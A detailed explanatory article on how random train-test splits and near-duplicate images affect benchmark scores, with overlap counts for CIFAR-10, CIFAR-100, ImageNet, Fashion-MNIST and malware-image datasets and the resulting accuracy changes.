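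The leaderboard principle is one proposed explanation for why heavy reuse of test sets has done so little damage. Under this principle, researchers publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best. Avrim Blum and Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm called the Ladder, which compares each new model's test error with the record. If the model beats the record by more than a set margin, the algorithm reports the new error. Otherwise it repeats the old record. Model builders therefore learn about the test set only when the reported record changes. With a starting record of 10% error and a margin of 0.1 points, that can happen at most 100 times, however many models they submit. Blum and Hardt proved that the reported record stays close to the best model's true error.

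Real benchmarks give researchers more information about the test set than the Ladder does. Anyone can download the CIFAR-10 test images and score a hundred model variants in private, so researchers see far more test scores than they publish. *Datasets* presents the principle as only one of many possible explanations.

The method also needs models that still make mistakes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts the best accuracy on MNIST at about 99.87%, or 13 errors on the whole test set, which leaves very little basis for ranking models. The method needs control over the training data too. Hardt notes that recent models learn from huge web crawls, so nobody knows which test-like examples each one has seen, and a weaker model may have "crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes training every model further on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

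### Users with other pictures

People use classifiers on their own pictures, which rarely come from the collection that the benchmark makers divided. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), a direct reply to Gorman and Bedrick, reports that random splits consistently overestimated how well systems would do on new data across varied language tasks, and that fixed splits did slightly better. The paper recommends collecting more diverse data or, where that is not feasible, splitting adversarially.

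Defenders of random splits can argue that no other source of test images is clearly better. A bank that processes cheques, a post office and a school all see different handwriting. NIST's original split, which trained on digits written by Census employees and tested on digits written by students, is of no particular interest to the bank. A newly collected test set would have its own quirks, and its score would be no better a measure of a digit reader's accuracy in general. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan go further, writing that a single accuracy figure for the best image classifiers has no scientific meaning because it depends so heavily on the data. In their view, benchmarks work because researchers use them mainly to answer questions about algorithms rather than populations.

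I think this is a good reply for a general research benchmark, as long as people use the score to rank models.

The argument for random splits is weaker when the users are known in advance. A hospital choosing a classifier, for example, cares most about how it performs on the hospital's own future patients. The argument also doesn't address near-duplicates. If a test image has a near-duplicate in the training set, a correct answer on it is poor evidence that the classifier will work on new pictures, even from the same source.

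## The case that random division makes the test too easy

Critics and defenders agree that a random split makes the test images resemble the training images, but critics object to this resemblance. They argue that images collected together are similar because they come from the same websites, search terms and photographers. A random split divides each group of similar images between the training and test sets, so a model can classify test images correctly by recognising their similarity to images it trained on. Critics conclude that the model's score overstates how well it would do on images collected separately.

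The dealing-out is simple arithmetic. If five sixths of a collection go to training, as in CIFAR-10, a test picture from a cluster of $k$ related pictures has at least one relative in training with a probability of about

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{k-1}$$

Under a random split in CIFAR-10's proportions, a test image with one leftover copy has an 83% chance of having that copy in training. The chance of at least one copy in training rises to 97% for an image in a cluster of three and to more than 99.9% in a cluster of five. Image collections from the web can contain many such clusters. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, calculate that a random split of their photographs of data-centre hardware would leave 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in training. In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of product pictures from online shops, shuffling the files left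 60.5% of test images with a pixel-identical copy in training.

It is less certain that a related picture in the training set helps, because it raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got the test picture wrong. Lobandi and colleagues measured the gain from leaked near-duplicates twice on the same hardware photographs. The gain was 3.0 percentage points when another AI model had labelled the test pictures and less than 0.1 when people had. A likely reason is that the labelling model makes the same mistake on a picture and its copy, so a classifier that has memorised the mistake gets credit for repeating it.

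Whether the score overstates anything depends on how the pictures resemble each other.

### Copies, related shots and a shared source

Copies are two files that come from the same photograph. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, call them near-duplicates if they differ only in later processing, such as a colour shift or rescaling. Recht and colleagues use a similar rule, which requires the same object in the same pose but allows for zoom, colour changes, stretching and small shifts. Copies are easy for a neural network to match because researchers usually train networks on randomly shifted, cropped and recoloured versions of each picture, and a near-duplicate in the test set may be almost identical to one of those versions.

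Related shots are different photographs of the same object, person or place, like the ten pictures of each dog in the kennel example. A wildlife camera takes them in bursts, and also over months or years as it photographs the same clearing. Related shots can be common even where copies are not. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in a public collection of brain-tumour scans, 569 of the 1,600 test images had a near-duplicate in the training folder. Only 773 test images had neither a near-duplicate nor a patient in common with the training folder, so up to 258 had no copy in training but came from a patient whose other scans the model had seen.

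Pictures with a shared source need have no object in common. They come from the same websites and search terms, in the same years, and the same annotators accepted them. Two different stealth bombers in CIFAR-10 are an example. (The boundaries are not sharp. Barz and Denzler have a further category, "very similar", for pictures whose differences show only at a second glance, and some of those may be related shots.)

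A critic can fairly call it a flaw in the split when copies of a picture land in both the training and test sets. The dataset makers could have removed the copies or kept each group of them on one side. A model's result on a test picture with a copy in training is weak evidence of how the model handles pictures it has not seen.

When a dataset contains related shots, whether a random split makes the test too easy depends on what the score is meant to show, as in the kennel example. If the score is meant to cover new dogs or patients, a group split fixes the problem, but it requires a record of which dog, patient or camera each picture came from, and often there is none. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) checked an archive of time series for shared subjects, devices and recording sessions, and had to label some splits "unknown" because no record could settle them.

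Any split of a single collection gives the training and test images a shared source. However CIFAR-10 is divided, both sides contain pictures that came from Tiny Images and that Krizhevsky's students found easy to name. If the records exist, splitting by search term or year can make the two sources partly different, but only a second collection can make them entirely different. The random split does not cause this resemblance, but it does ensure that no one can detect it from the test score.

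### Recognising a dataset by its pictures

The best-known evidence that image collections differ comes from *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). Torralba and Efros took 1,000 random images from each of twelve datasets, including Tiny Images, and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

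Datasets built for different purposes contain different things, such as street scenes in one and single objects in another. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five datasets, and the classifier still identified the source dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

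To measure the effect on performance, they then trained one classifier on each of six datasets to find the images that contain a car, and tested all six classifiers on all six datasets. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a classifier ranks the images with cars above the rest. Random ranking would score about 5.

| Dataset | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on the other five (mean) | Trained on one of the other five, tested on it (mean) |
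|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 34.1 |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

On average, scores fell by about half when classifiers were tested on datasets other than the one they were trained on. Some classifiers seemed to do better on other datasets, such as the ImageNet classifier for "person", which scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on average elsewhere. But that average includes Caltech-101 and MSRC, where people are easy to find and the same classifier scored 76.7 and 61.0. On ImageNet's own test images, the classifiers trained on other datasets averaged only 13.1, compared with 20.7 for the ImageNet classifier.

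Torralba and Efros argue that the fault cannot lie with the algorithms alone. If the only cars in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will learn from it that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car.

Newer methods have not closed the gap. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), which used features from a deep network, the difference between test scores on the dataset used for training and on other datasets remained almost as large. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network to tell apart three huge web collections, chosen because they should be hard to distinguish. It was right on 84.7% of held-out images. Guessing would give 33.3%, and twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%. When Liu and He shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, a network was still right on 68.4%.

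As a control, Liu and He drew three random subsets of a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 images per subset, the network could memorise the training images perfectly, but it did no better than guessing on held-out images. Random subsets of one collection have no systematic differences, as defenders of random splits claim. For the same reason, testing on one such subset does not reveal the losses in the table.

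The six datasets that Torralba and Efros compared had different makers, aims and labelling rules, so their results do not show that random division caused those losses. Recht and colleagues note that one should expect large drops between such collections. Repeating one collection procedure as faithfully as possible is a more demanding test of a benchmark score.

### Why a random test set cannot expose shortcuts

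Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how a model can exploit a shared source without memorising any picture. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on training images and i.i.d. test images but fails when conditions change.

Their toy example is a set of pictures showing either a star or a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on them classified new pictures with the same arrangement very well. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned the location rather than the shape.

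At least three rules solve the original task: look at the shape, look at the location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. An i.i.d. test cannot tell these apart. Let $\delta$ be the share of pictures from the source $D$ on which two rules $f$ and $g$ give different answers. Then

$$\left|L_D(f)-L_D(g)\right|\le\delta$$

In the toy example $\delta$ is zero, so the rules get identical scores however large the test set is. In real collections $\delta$ is small but not zero. If nearly all the cows in a collection stand on grass, a grass detector and a cow detector disagree on only a few pictures and get nearly the same test score.

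Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Removing copies would not solve this problem, which can occur even when every X-ray shows a different patient. Geirhos and colleagues want researchers to test routinely on images that differ systematically from the training images. They ask that each test have a clear shift, have a well-defined correct solution, and be hard enough that most current models struggle. Defenders of random splits have reason to distrust the last requirement. If someone selects a test because models fail it, those failures give little information about how often users will meet such images.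 Geirhos and colleagues also write that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

### The direct reply, from language research

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, a reply to Gorman and Bedrick, Anders Søgaard and three colleagues at Google Research compared random-split scores on seven language tasks with scores on new text from similar sources. They also built adversarial splits by choosing a random sentence and putting its nearest neighbours in the test set, so that the test sentences were clustered in one part of the data.

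The table shows six of the tasks. Each number is the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model removed, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline.

| Task | New sample | Random split | Adversarial split | On the new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | another news agency | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Recognising which word a sentence contains | another book collection | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
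| Spotting two swapped words | another book collection | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | a later year | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis in tweets | a later day | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Sorting headlines by genre | a later year | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random split overestimated performance on all seven tasks, including rating translations, which uses a different scale. Adversarial splits came closer overall, but they overestimated performance on four tasks and underestimated it on three.

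Random splits can also affect the ranking of models, and in one comparison a researcher relying on them would have kept the model that did worse on the new sample. When the team removed the tagger's last layer, which chooses the tags of a sentence jointly, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on the random split but rose significantly, from 0.927 to 0.930, on the new sample.

Søgaard and colleagues argue that any user would expect a decent system to handle these new samples. This is their answer to the objection that the samples come from different sources, so results on a random split never guaranteed anything about them. For the tagging data, they also measured how different the new sample was from the original collection. A simple word-based classifier could tell two sections of the original collection apart 64% of the time, and one of those sections from the new sample only slightly more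 often, 69% of the time.

The table partly supports the defender. The two widest gaps, 0.25 and 0.36, belong to the tasks with a different book collection, while the gaps for text from the next day or year were between 0.03 and 0.06. Time alone can matter, however. The team trained one headline model on articles from 1994 to 1998 and another on articles from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on articles from 2004. The model trained on older articles had only about half the other's advantage over copying the article's first sentence. One small cause was that newspapers had been switching from "U.S." to "US". Shuffling the articles from all those years together would have hidden the change.

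None of these tasks involves images, so the study supports the general argument without measuring anything about CIFAR-10.

### When copies also turn up in use

The critics' case against copies assumes that users will rarely show the model a picture it was trained on. Barz and Denzler write that near-copies "will rarely appear in real-world applications", but they do not measure how often they do. Copies are routine in some applications. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018), which covers models that learn from source code, advises first asking what data the model will receive in use, and accepts that for some tools this data includes duplicates.

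Lobandi and colleagues keep the copies in their collection of hardware photographs because resellers reuse one another's product pictures, each adding a watermark. A program that sorts online listings will encounter many copies of pictures it trained on, and it must classify those correctly too. But copies will be rare on a recycling belt, where a camera takes a new photograph of each drive.

Let $\pi$ be the share of pictures in use that have a copy in the training set, $a_c$ the model's accuracy on those and $a_n$ its accuracy on the others. What the user experiences is

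$$\pi\,a_c+(1-\pi)\,a_n$$

A model that gets 95% right on copies and 65% on other pictures would score 87.5% on a random split of the hardware photographs, where 75% of the test photographs would have a copy in training. If only 20% of the listings it sees in use have a copy in training, it would score 71% on them. On the recycling belt it would score about 65%.

The presence of copies in use therefore does not justify the random split. The split's value of $\pi$ depends on the cluster sizes and the proportion of images held back, so it would match the user's only by chance. A group split sets $\pi$ to zero, which is right for the belt and too harsh for the listings. Reporting $a_c$ and $a_n$ separately serves both users. However, a score that includes copies is inflated only relative to a use without them, which limits what critics can claim.

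### What each side predicts

Critics expect scores to fall when new images replace the test images that duplicate training images. Barz and Denzler also raise the possibility that larger networks have gained the most from these duplicates because they memorise better. If so, some published progress would disappear and the ranking of models would change.

If a share $o$ of the test images have copies in the training set, and a model would have had accuracy $a_n$ on them without the copies, the copies can raise its score by at most $o(1-a_n)$. With 10% overlap, that is one percentage point if $a_n$ is 90% and three points if it is 70%. Defenders of random splits therefore expect scores to drop only slightly when the copies are removed from a benchmark where models already do well. They also expect the drop to be similar for all strong models, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

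Defenders and critics of random splits differ more in what they predict for newly collected images. If the old test set is a fair sample and the new images come from the same source, a model's scores on the two sets should agree up to sampling error. A defender who sees a larger drop will conclude that the new images came from a different source or that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set. Critics expect a clear drop even when the collection is carefully repeated, because a new team working later never reproduces the source exactly. Critics who mainly blame copies of training images should expect the drop to almost disappear once those copies are removed from the old test set, while those who blame the shared source should expect most of it to remain.

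Both sides predict that scores should hardly change if the old images are shuffled and divided again. Recht and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 by training three networks on five new random divisions of the images, and every score was within about a point of the original.

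## How many test images have near-copies in the training set

The train-test overlap is the share of test images that have an exact or near-duplicate in the training set, and it limits how much copies can raise a score. Three research groups have measured the overlap in CIFAR-10 and found 2.9%, 4.8% and 8%. They used different search methods and definitions of a copy, both of which affect the count.

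CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test and 50,000 training images, which makes 500 million pairs. A person who spent one second on each pair would need almost 16 years. Researchers therefore use software to pick out the pairs most likely to be copies and look only at those, so they miss any real copy that the software ranks too low.

### How software looks for copies

Krizhevsky removed duplicates from CIFAR-10 using pixel distance, which catches re-saved files but often misses shifted images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) shows how hard it is to choose a cut-off. The researchers wanted to exclude copies of the CIFAR test images when training on Tiny Images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, most images within a distance of 765 of a test image were real copies, but some copies lay farther away. Another team's looser definition would have flagged nearly 14 million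 images as copies of 10,000 test images, almost all of them wrongly.

The researchers removed about 24,000 images from Tiny Images for CIFAR-10. About 10,000 of these must be the test images themselves, because every CIFAR-10 image is also in Tiny Images. The other 14,000 or so are further copies, more than one per test image on average.

Structural similarity (SSIM) is less sensitive to changes in brightness. It compares two pictures through a small window that moves across both. At each position it combines the average brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the pixels in the two windows:

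$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and identical windows score 1. Adding 30 to every value in a picture brightens it and produces a pixel distance of about 1,660, well beyond the cut-off of 765, but a window with an average brightness of 100 still scores about 0.97. SSIM does badly on shifted, mirrored or zoomed copies because it always compares windows at the same position.

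A perceptual hash reduces a picture to a short string of bits. The common version, pHash, shrinks the picture, discards the colour and records the coarse pattern of light and dark in 64 bits. Software then counts the bits that differ between two pictures, which is fast enough for millions of images. Re-saving or resizing a picture changes few bits, but rotating it, mirroring it or cropping it heavily changes many. Two different pictures with a similar layout can also match by accident. (An ordinary file hash changes completely when a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only perfect copies.)

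Neural networks offer another measure. Barz and Denzler trained a small network on the CIFAR training images and used the numbers in one of its last layers, called features, as a description of each picture. They scaled each description to length 1, so the distance $d$ between two of them depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$d^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$$

For each test image, they looked up the closest training image. The network was trained on many shifted and otherwise altered versions of every training image, so an altered copy should end up close to its original. But learning to tell trucks from ships does little to separate two red fire trucks, so the closest image may be a different truck, with the real copy second closest.

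Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, tested how well three ready-made networks find altered copies. They rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured 5,000 photographs and checked whether the closest match in a collection of 31,783 was the original. All three networks always found the right match when the photograph was unaltered. DINOv2 was best at matching recoloured photographs but did poorly on crops and rotations. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, did well on crops, mirroring and resizing, and Ramos and colleagues chose it for their counts.

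Every picture has a closest match, so researchers also need a rule for deciding which matches are copies. Ramos and colleagues required a cosine similarity (the $\cos\theta$ above) of at least 0.95. Only 16% of the altered photographs were still that similar to their originals. Some of the alterations, such as inverted colours, are probably rare among real copies on the web, but this cut-off will still miss some copies.

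### Why people check the matches

Instead of relying on a strict similarity cut-off, researchers can inspect the candidate matches. In *Reversible Column Networks* (2022), software flagged more than 10,000 suspicious matches between a web-crawled training set and ImageNet's validation images, and the researchers found about 1,200 real copies among them. Counting every flagged match as a copy would have overstated the overlap about eightfold.

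Barz and Denzler sorted image pairs from most to least similar, and a single annotator worked down the list until 20 pairs in a row were different pictures. If one pair in twenty was still a copy at that depth, the chance that the next 20 pairs contained none was $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The annotator could easily have stopped while many copies remained further down the list.

### Three counts for CIFAR-10

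Barz and Denzler replaced the copies they found with new pictures and published the cleaned test set as ciFAIR-10. *Watertight Data Splits* (Whitton, 2025), a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports a search for copies that remained in ciFAIR-10. The table compares the three counts.

| Count by | Search | What counted as a copy | Test images with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
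| Recht and colleagues | For every test image, the ten closest training images by pixel distance and the ten closest by SSIM, all checked by eye | Same object in the same pose, allowing for zoom, colour, stretching and small shifts | about 800 (8%) |
| Barz and Denzler | The closest training image by network features, checked by eye until 20 in a row were different | Same shot with different processing, or pictures that differ only at a second glance | 286 (2.9%) |
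| Whitton | Several measures, including SSIM and pHash, applied to the cleaned test set | Roughly the same information, allowing for colour changes, rotation, noise, scaling and cropping | 482 (4.8%), including the 286 |

Barz and Denzler's main figure for CIFAR-10 is 3.25%, which combines 286 test images that have a copy in the training set with 39 whose copy is in the test set itself. Only the 286 count as train-test overlap. The other 39 make the score a little less precise, since the same picture counts twice, but they don't give a model any answers in advance.

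Recht and colleagues found almost three times as many near-copies as Barz and Denzler, and different definitions alone probably do not explain the gap. Recht and colleagues' rule includes separate shots of the same parked car taken a moment apart. But Barz and Denzler also had a category for very similar pictures, and included those in their total of 286.

The searches differed more. Recht and colleagues checked up to 20 candidates for each of the 10,000 test images, while Barz and Denzler checked one candidate per image and stopped partway down the list. Whitton's recount supports this explanation, since it used other measures and found 196 more copies in a test set that Barz and Denzler had already cleaned. That closes more than a third of the gap between 286 and 800 copies. Some of the 196 may be replacement pictures that Barz and Denzler had added, in which case the original CIFAR-10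 has slightly fewer than 482 copies.

Whitton warns that none of the measures finds every copy, and has announced a further cleaned set called ciFAIRer. The best estimate is therefore that at least 3% of CIFAR-10 test images, and probably about 5%, have a copy in the training set. The estimate rises to as many as 8% if any picture of the same object in the same pose counts as a copy.

The copies are spread unevenly across the classes. Barz and Denzler list 59 test images with duplicates among the frogs, 55 among the automobiles and 47 among the airplanes, but only 11 among the cats. Their class counts add up to 308, which matches neither 286 nor 325. Search terms with the same meaning, such as "bufo americanus" and "american toad", may be one source of the copies. But cats have just as many synonyms, including "house cat", "domestic cat" and "felis catus", so synonyms can't be the whole explanation.

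### CIFAR-100

For CIFAR-100, Barz and Denzler found 891 test images with a copy in the training set and 104 with a copy in the test set. Their widely quoted 10% combines the two, and the train-test overlap alone is 8.9%. Whitton's search of the cleaned version added only about 4% to the 891. The class with the most duplicates is cockroach, where 33 of the 100 test images have them, followed by orange with 29 and lawn mower with 28. Bowl, bus and forest have none.

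Barz and Denzler suggest two reasons why CIFAR-100 has so many more copies than CIFAR-10. They suppose that it is easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 different pictures of maple trees. They also found exact duplicates in CIFAR-100 and none in CIFAR-10, and suspect that the makers of CIFAR-100 skipped the duplicate removal. Krizhevsky, however, says the two datasets were collected in the same way.

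A third possible reason is that the CIFAR-100 test images had more copies in Tiny Images, the parent collection. The researchers removed about 60,000 images from it as copies of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 24,000 for CIFAR-10. If the test images themselves account for 10,000 in each case, the CIFAR-100 images had about 50,000 further copies and the CIFAR-10 images about 14,000. An equally careful clean-up of both datasets would then have left more copies in CIFAR-100.

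### Where a random split puts the copies

If a CIFAR-10 test image has exactly one copy in its class, that twin has an 83% chance of being in the training set, as calculated earlier. By the same reasoning, about 69.4% of twin pairs should have both images in the training set, 27.8% should have one image in each set, and 2.8% should have both in the test set. There should therefore be about ten pairs divided between the two sets for every pair entirely in the test set.

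Barz and Denzler's counts are roughly what one would expect from a shuffle that took no account of copies, which is how Krizhevsky describes the split. Given the 286 copies they found between the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, such a shuffle would put about 29 pairs inside the test set, and they found 39 copies there. For CIFAR-100, they found 891 copies between the two sets, which would mean about 88 pairs inside the test set, and they found 104 copies there. If they counted both pictures of each pair inside the test set, the predictions double to about 57 and 176, and the counts for both datasets fall between the two predictions.

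The number of near-copy pairs divided between the training and test sets gives an estimate of how many pairs the 2009 clean-up left in CIFAR-10. If 27.8% of pairs are divided this way, 286 divided pairs imply about 1,030 pairs among the 60,000 images, and Recht and colleagues' figure of 800 implies about 2,900. Any new random split in the same proportions would leave about as many test images with a near-copy in the training set.

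The proportions of the split matter too, because a larger training set is good for the model but is also more likely to contain a test image's near-copy. If Krizhevsky had held back half of each class, the near-copy would have been in the training set only half the time.

The calculation assumes that copies come in pairs and have the same label. In larger clusters, a test image is more likely to have a copy in training, as the formula for $k$ related pictures shows. Copies with different labels hardly change this chance, because the split drew the same fraction of images from every class.

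### Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes from an online shop and was designed as a harder replacement for MNIST. In *Training on Test Data*, Geier (2019) ranked pairs of its images by network features and checked them by eye, as Barz and Denzler did, moving on to the next class after judging 20 pairs to be different. Geier removed 5.98% of the 10,000 test images.

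Geier's definition is unusually broad. Geier counted two garments as very similar if their shapes matched to within 10 pixels, their outlines were 90% alike, their tones looked the same at a glance, and they differed in at most one feature, such as buttons, a zipper or a pattern. The pictures are only 28 pixels wide, so many of these pairs may show different products. Geier accepted this, reasoning that a benchmark should test what a model has learned beyond its training images, even if the remaining test images are less typical of the real world.

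Ramos and colleagues found that 1.58% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most researchers use as the test set, were identical to a training image and another 1.78% were nearly identical. Together that is about 1,680 images, or 3.4%. The other four datasets they checked for overlap between their own splits all had some. Overlap was lowest in TextCaps, a set of captioned photographs, at 0.69% of test images. It was highest in GCC, a collection of web pictures with captions, followed by COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs, where 3% of the 2017 validation images were nearly identical to a training image.

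Ramos and colleagues consider these counts conservative because the similarity cut-off misses so many altered copies. The cut-off could also let in false matches. In their trials, at most about two in ten million unrelated pairs passed the 0.95 cut-off. ImageNet's validation and training images make 64 billion pairs, so that rate would produce about 13,000 false matches. Ramos and colleagues flagged far fewer images, so the real rate must be lower, but the trials do not show how many of the nearly identical pairs are genuine. They also write that such pairs often show the same person or object in a different pose, which Recht and colleagues' definition would exclude.

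ImageNet's validation set has 789 images that are identical to an image in the training set, and 778 of them have a different label from their copy. This may be because ImageNet's makers removed copies within each class but not between classes, as Torralba and colleagues did with the nouns in Tiny Images.

None of these audits examined SVHN, and the usual methods would be hard to apply to it. Photographs of the digit 1 on two different house-number plates of the same make can look identical, so a person comparing them could not tell whether they show the same plate.

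### Copies under different names

Benchmark makers often remove copies by comparing file hashes or identifiers, which fails when the same picture has two names. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits ten benchmarks of images made from computer programs, most of them malicious. Software typically makes these images by reading each byte of a program as a shade of grey and wrapping the sequence into rows. A classifier then learns to recognise, for example, a program's malware family.

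MalNet-Tiny, one of these benchmarks, includes only one program per file hash. But two Android apps that differ only in a signing certificate have different file hashes and produce the same picture. Larson and Leach compared the pixels instead and found that 14.9% of the test images were identical to a training image. The table gives the overlap for five of the ten benchmarks. Near-duplicates are pictures whose 64-bit pHashes differ in at most four bits.

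| Benchmark | Split | Identical pixels in training | Identical or near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumpware10 | published | 0% | 14.6% |
| Malimg | random | 14.6% | 33% |
| MalNet-Tiny | published | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| MaleX | random | 13.1% | 40.5% |
| MaleVis | published | 5.1% | 50.6% |

The share of MaleVis test images with a near-copy in the training set depends heavily on the definition of a near-copy. It is 5.1% if the pixels must be identical, 38.3% if the pHashes must be identical, and 50.6% if the pHashes may differ by up to four bits. To check that four bits was not too loose, Larson and Leach measured how often two images that close had different labels. On five of the seven benchmarks they checked this way, at most 0.15% of such pairs did, compared with 50% to 99% of random pairs.

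These rates are far higher than in CIFAR because a malware family consists of variants of the same code. Turning programs into pictures also raises the rates. In another of the ten collections, Larson and Leach found that 19.7% of the pictures were near-duplicates, but only 2.2% of the programs were near-duplicates when compared by lists of their technical properties. Shrinking photographs to 32 by 32 pixels may have a similar effect in CIFAR, since it removes details that would distinguish two similar shots.

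Spica, a collection of human ratings for image captions, uses different image identifiers in its training and test sets, even when the images are the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, hashed the pixels and found that the 75,535 identifiers refer to only 61,571 distinct images. Of the 3,287 test images, 1,289 (39.2%) are also in the training set.

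Most of these images have different captions in the training and test sets. Only 2.2% of the test ratings are for an image and caption that both occur in the training set, so a program that learns to rate captions is rarely tested on a pair it was trained on. For an image classifier, which uses only the picture, the relevant figure would be 39.2%.

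## How much near-copies raise the score

Recht and colleagues estimated how much near-copies raise CIFAR-10 scores. Most of their models were right on 99% to 100% of the test images that have a near-copy in the training set, which by their count are 8% of the total. Suppose a model scores 93% on the full test set, as the standard VGG and ResNet networks do, and gets every copied image right. Its accuracy $a_n$ on the other 92% of the images then satisfies

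$$0.93 = 0.92\,a_n + 0.08\times 1.00$$

which gives about 92.4%. The copies add about 0.6 percentage points.

Near-copies raise the score less for better models. The same calculation gives a gain of 0.3 points for a model that scores 97% and 1.6 points for one that scores 82%, the lowest score in the study. Networks that scored 93% dropped about eight points on newly collected images, and Recht and colleagues conclude that near-copies explain at most one point of that drop.

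The calculation assumes that test images with near-copies in the training set would be as easy as the rest if those copies were missing. Researchers can't confirm this from the accuracy of a model trained on the copies, so they have to change the test set or the training set.

### Replacing the copied images

Barz and Denzler left the training sets unchanged and replaced 325 CIFAR-10 test images and 995 CIFAR-100 test images with new pictures from Tiny Images. The replaced images included the few whose copy was in the test set itself. A person compared each candidate with its three closest matches in the existing data and accepted it only if it duplicated none of them. For CIFAR-10 they followed Krizhevsky's instructions to the students. They knew of no published instructions for CIFAR-100, but saw that it contained cartoons, line drawings and pictures with several objects, so they accepted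 some of those too.

They then trained six network designs, from a plain network with 11 layers to one with 272, and tested each on the old and new test sets. The table gives the error rates in percent and the rise in percentage points.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | Rise | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 0.52 | 27.82 | 31.34 | 3.52 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 0.51 | 26.05 | 29.24 | 3.19 |
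| WRN-28-10 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 0.36 | 18.95 | 21.48 | 2.53 |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90 | 4.20 | 0.30 | 18.62 | 21.02 | 2.40 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56 | 3.95 | 0.39 | 18.38 | 20.84 | 2.46 |
| PyramidNet-272 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 0.42 | 17.05 | 19.38 | 2.33 |

The error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.73 for CIFAR-100. ResNet-110's error on the test images with a copy in the training set was 0% for CIFAR-10 and 2.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets.

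The paper's abstract reports a drop in accuracy "of between 9% and 14%", but these figures are relative increases in error, not percentage points. For example, PyramidNet's error on CIFAR-100 rose from 17.05% to 19.38%, which is 13.7% more errors but a drop in accuracy of only 2.33 points. The smallest relative increase in the table is 7.7%, for DenseNet on CIFAR-10.

Removing the copies did not change the ranking of the six networks on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only WRN and DenseNet swapped places, and they had been one error apart on 10,000 images. Barz and Denzler had suspected that copies might favour the networks with the most capacity to memorise, but these results show little sign of that. If every network gets the copied images right, the copies cannot change the order, but they make the differences between networks look smaller because the networks differ on fewer images. PyramidNet's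 lead over ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 grew from 9.0 to 9.9 points without the copies.

However, all six networks can memorise the whole training set. Barz and Denzler point out that a smaller network that generalises just as well but cannot memorise the copies would have scored worse on the original test sets, and its designers might never have published it.

### How hard the replacement pictures were

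The ciFAIR gap also depends on how hard the new pictures are. The following is this reference's own calculation from the published error rates. ResNet-110 made 526 errors on the CIFAR-10 test set and 577 on ciFAIR-10. If it made no errors on the 325 images that Barz and Denzler removed, all 526 errors were on the other 9,675 images, an error rate of 5.4%. Those images are still in ciFAIR-10, so the 51 additional errors must be on the 325 replacements, an error rate of about 16%.

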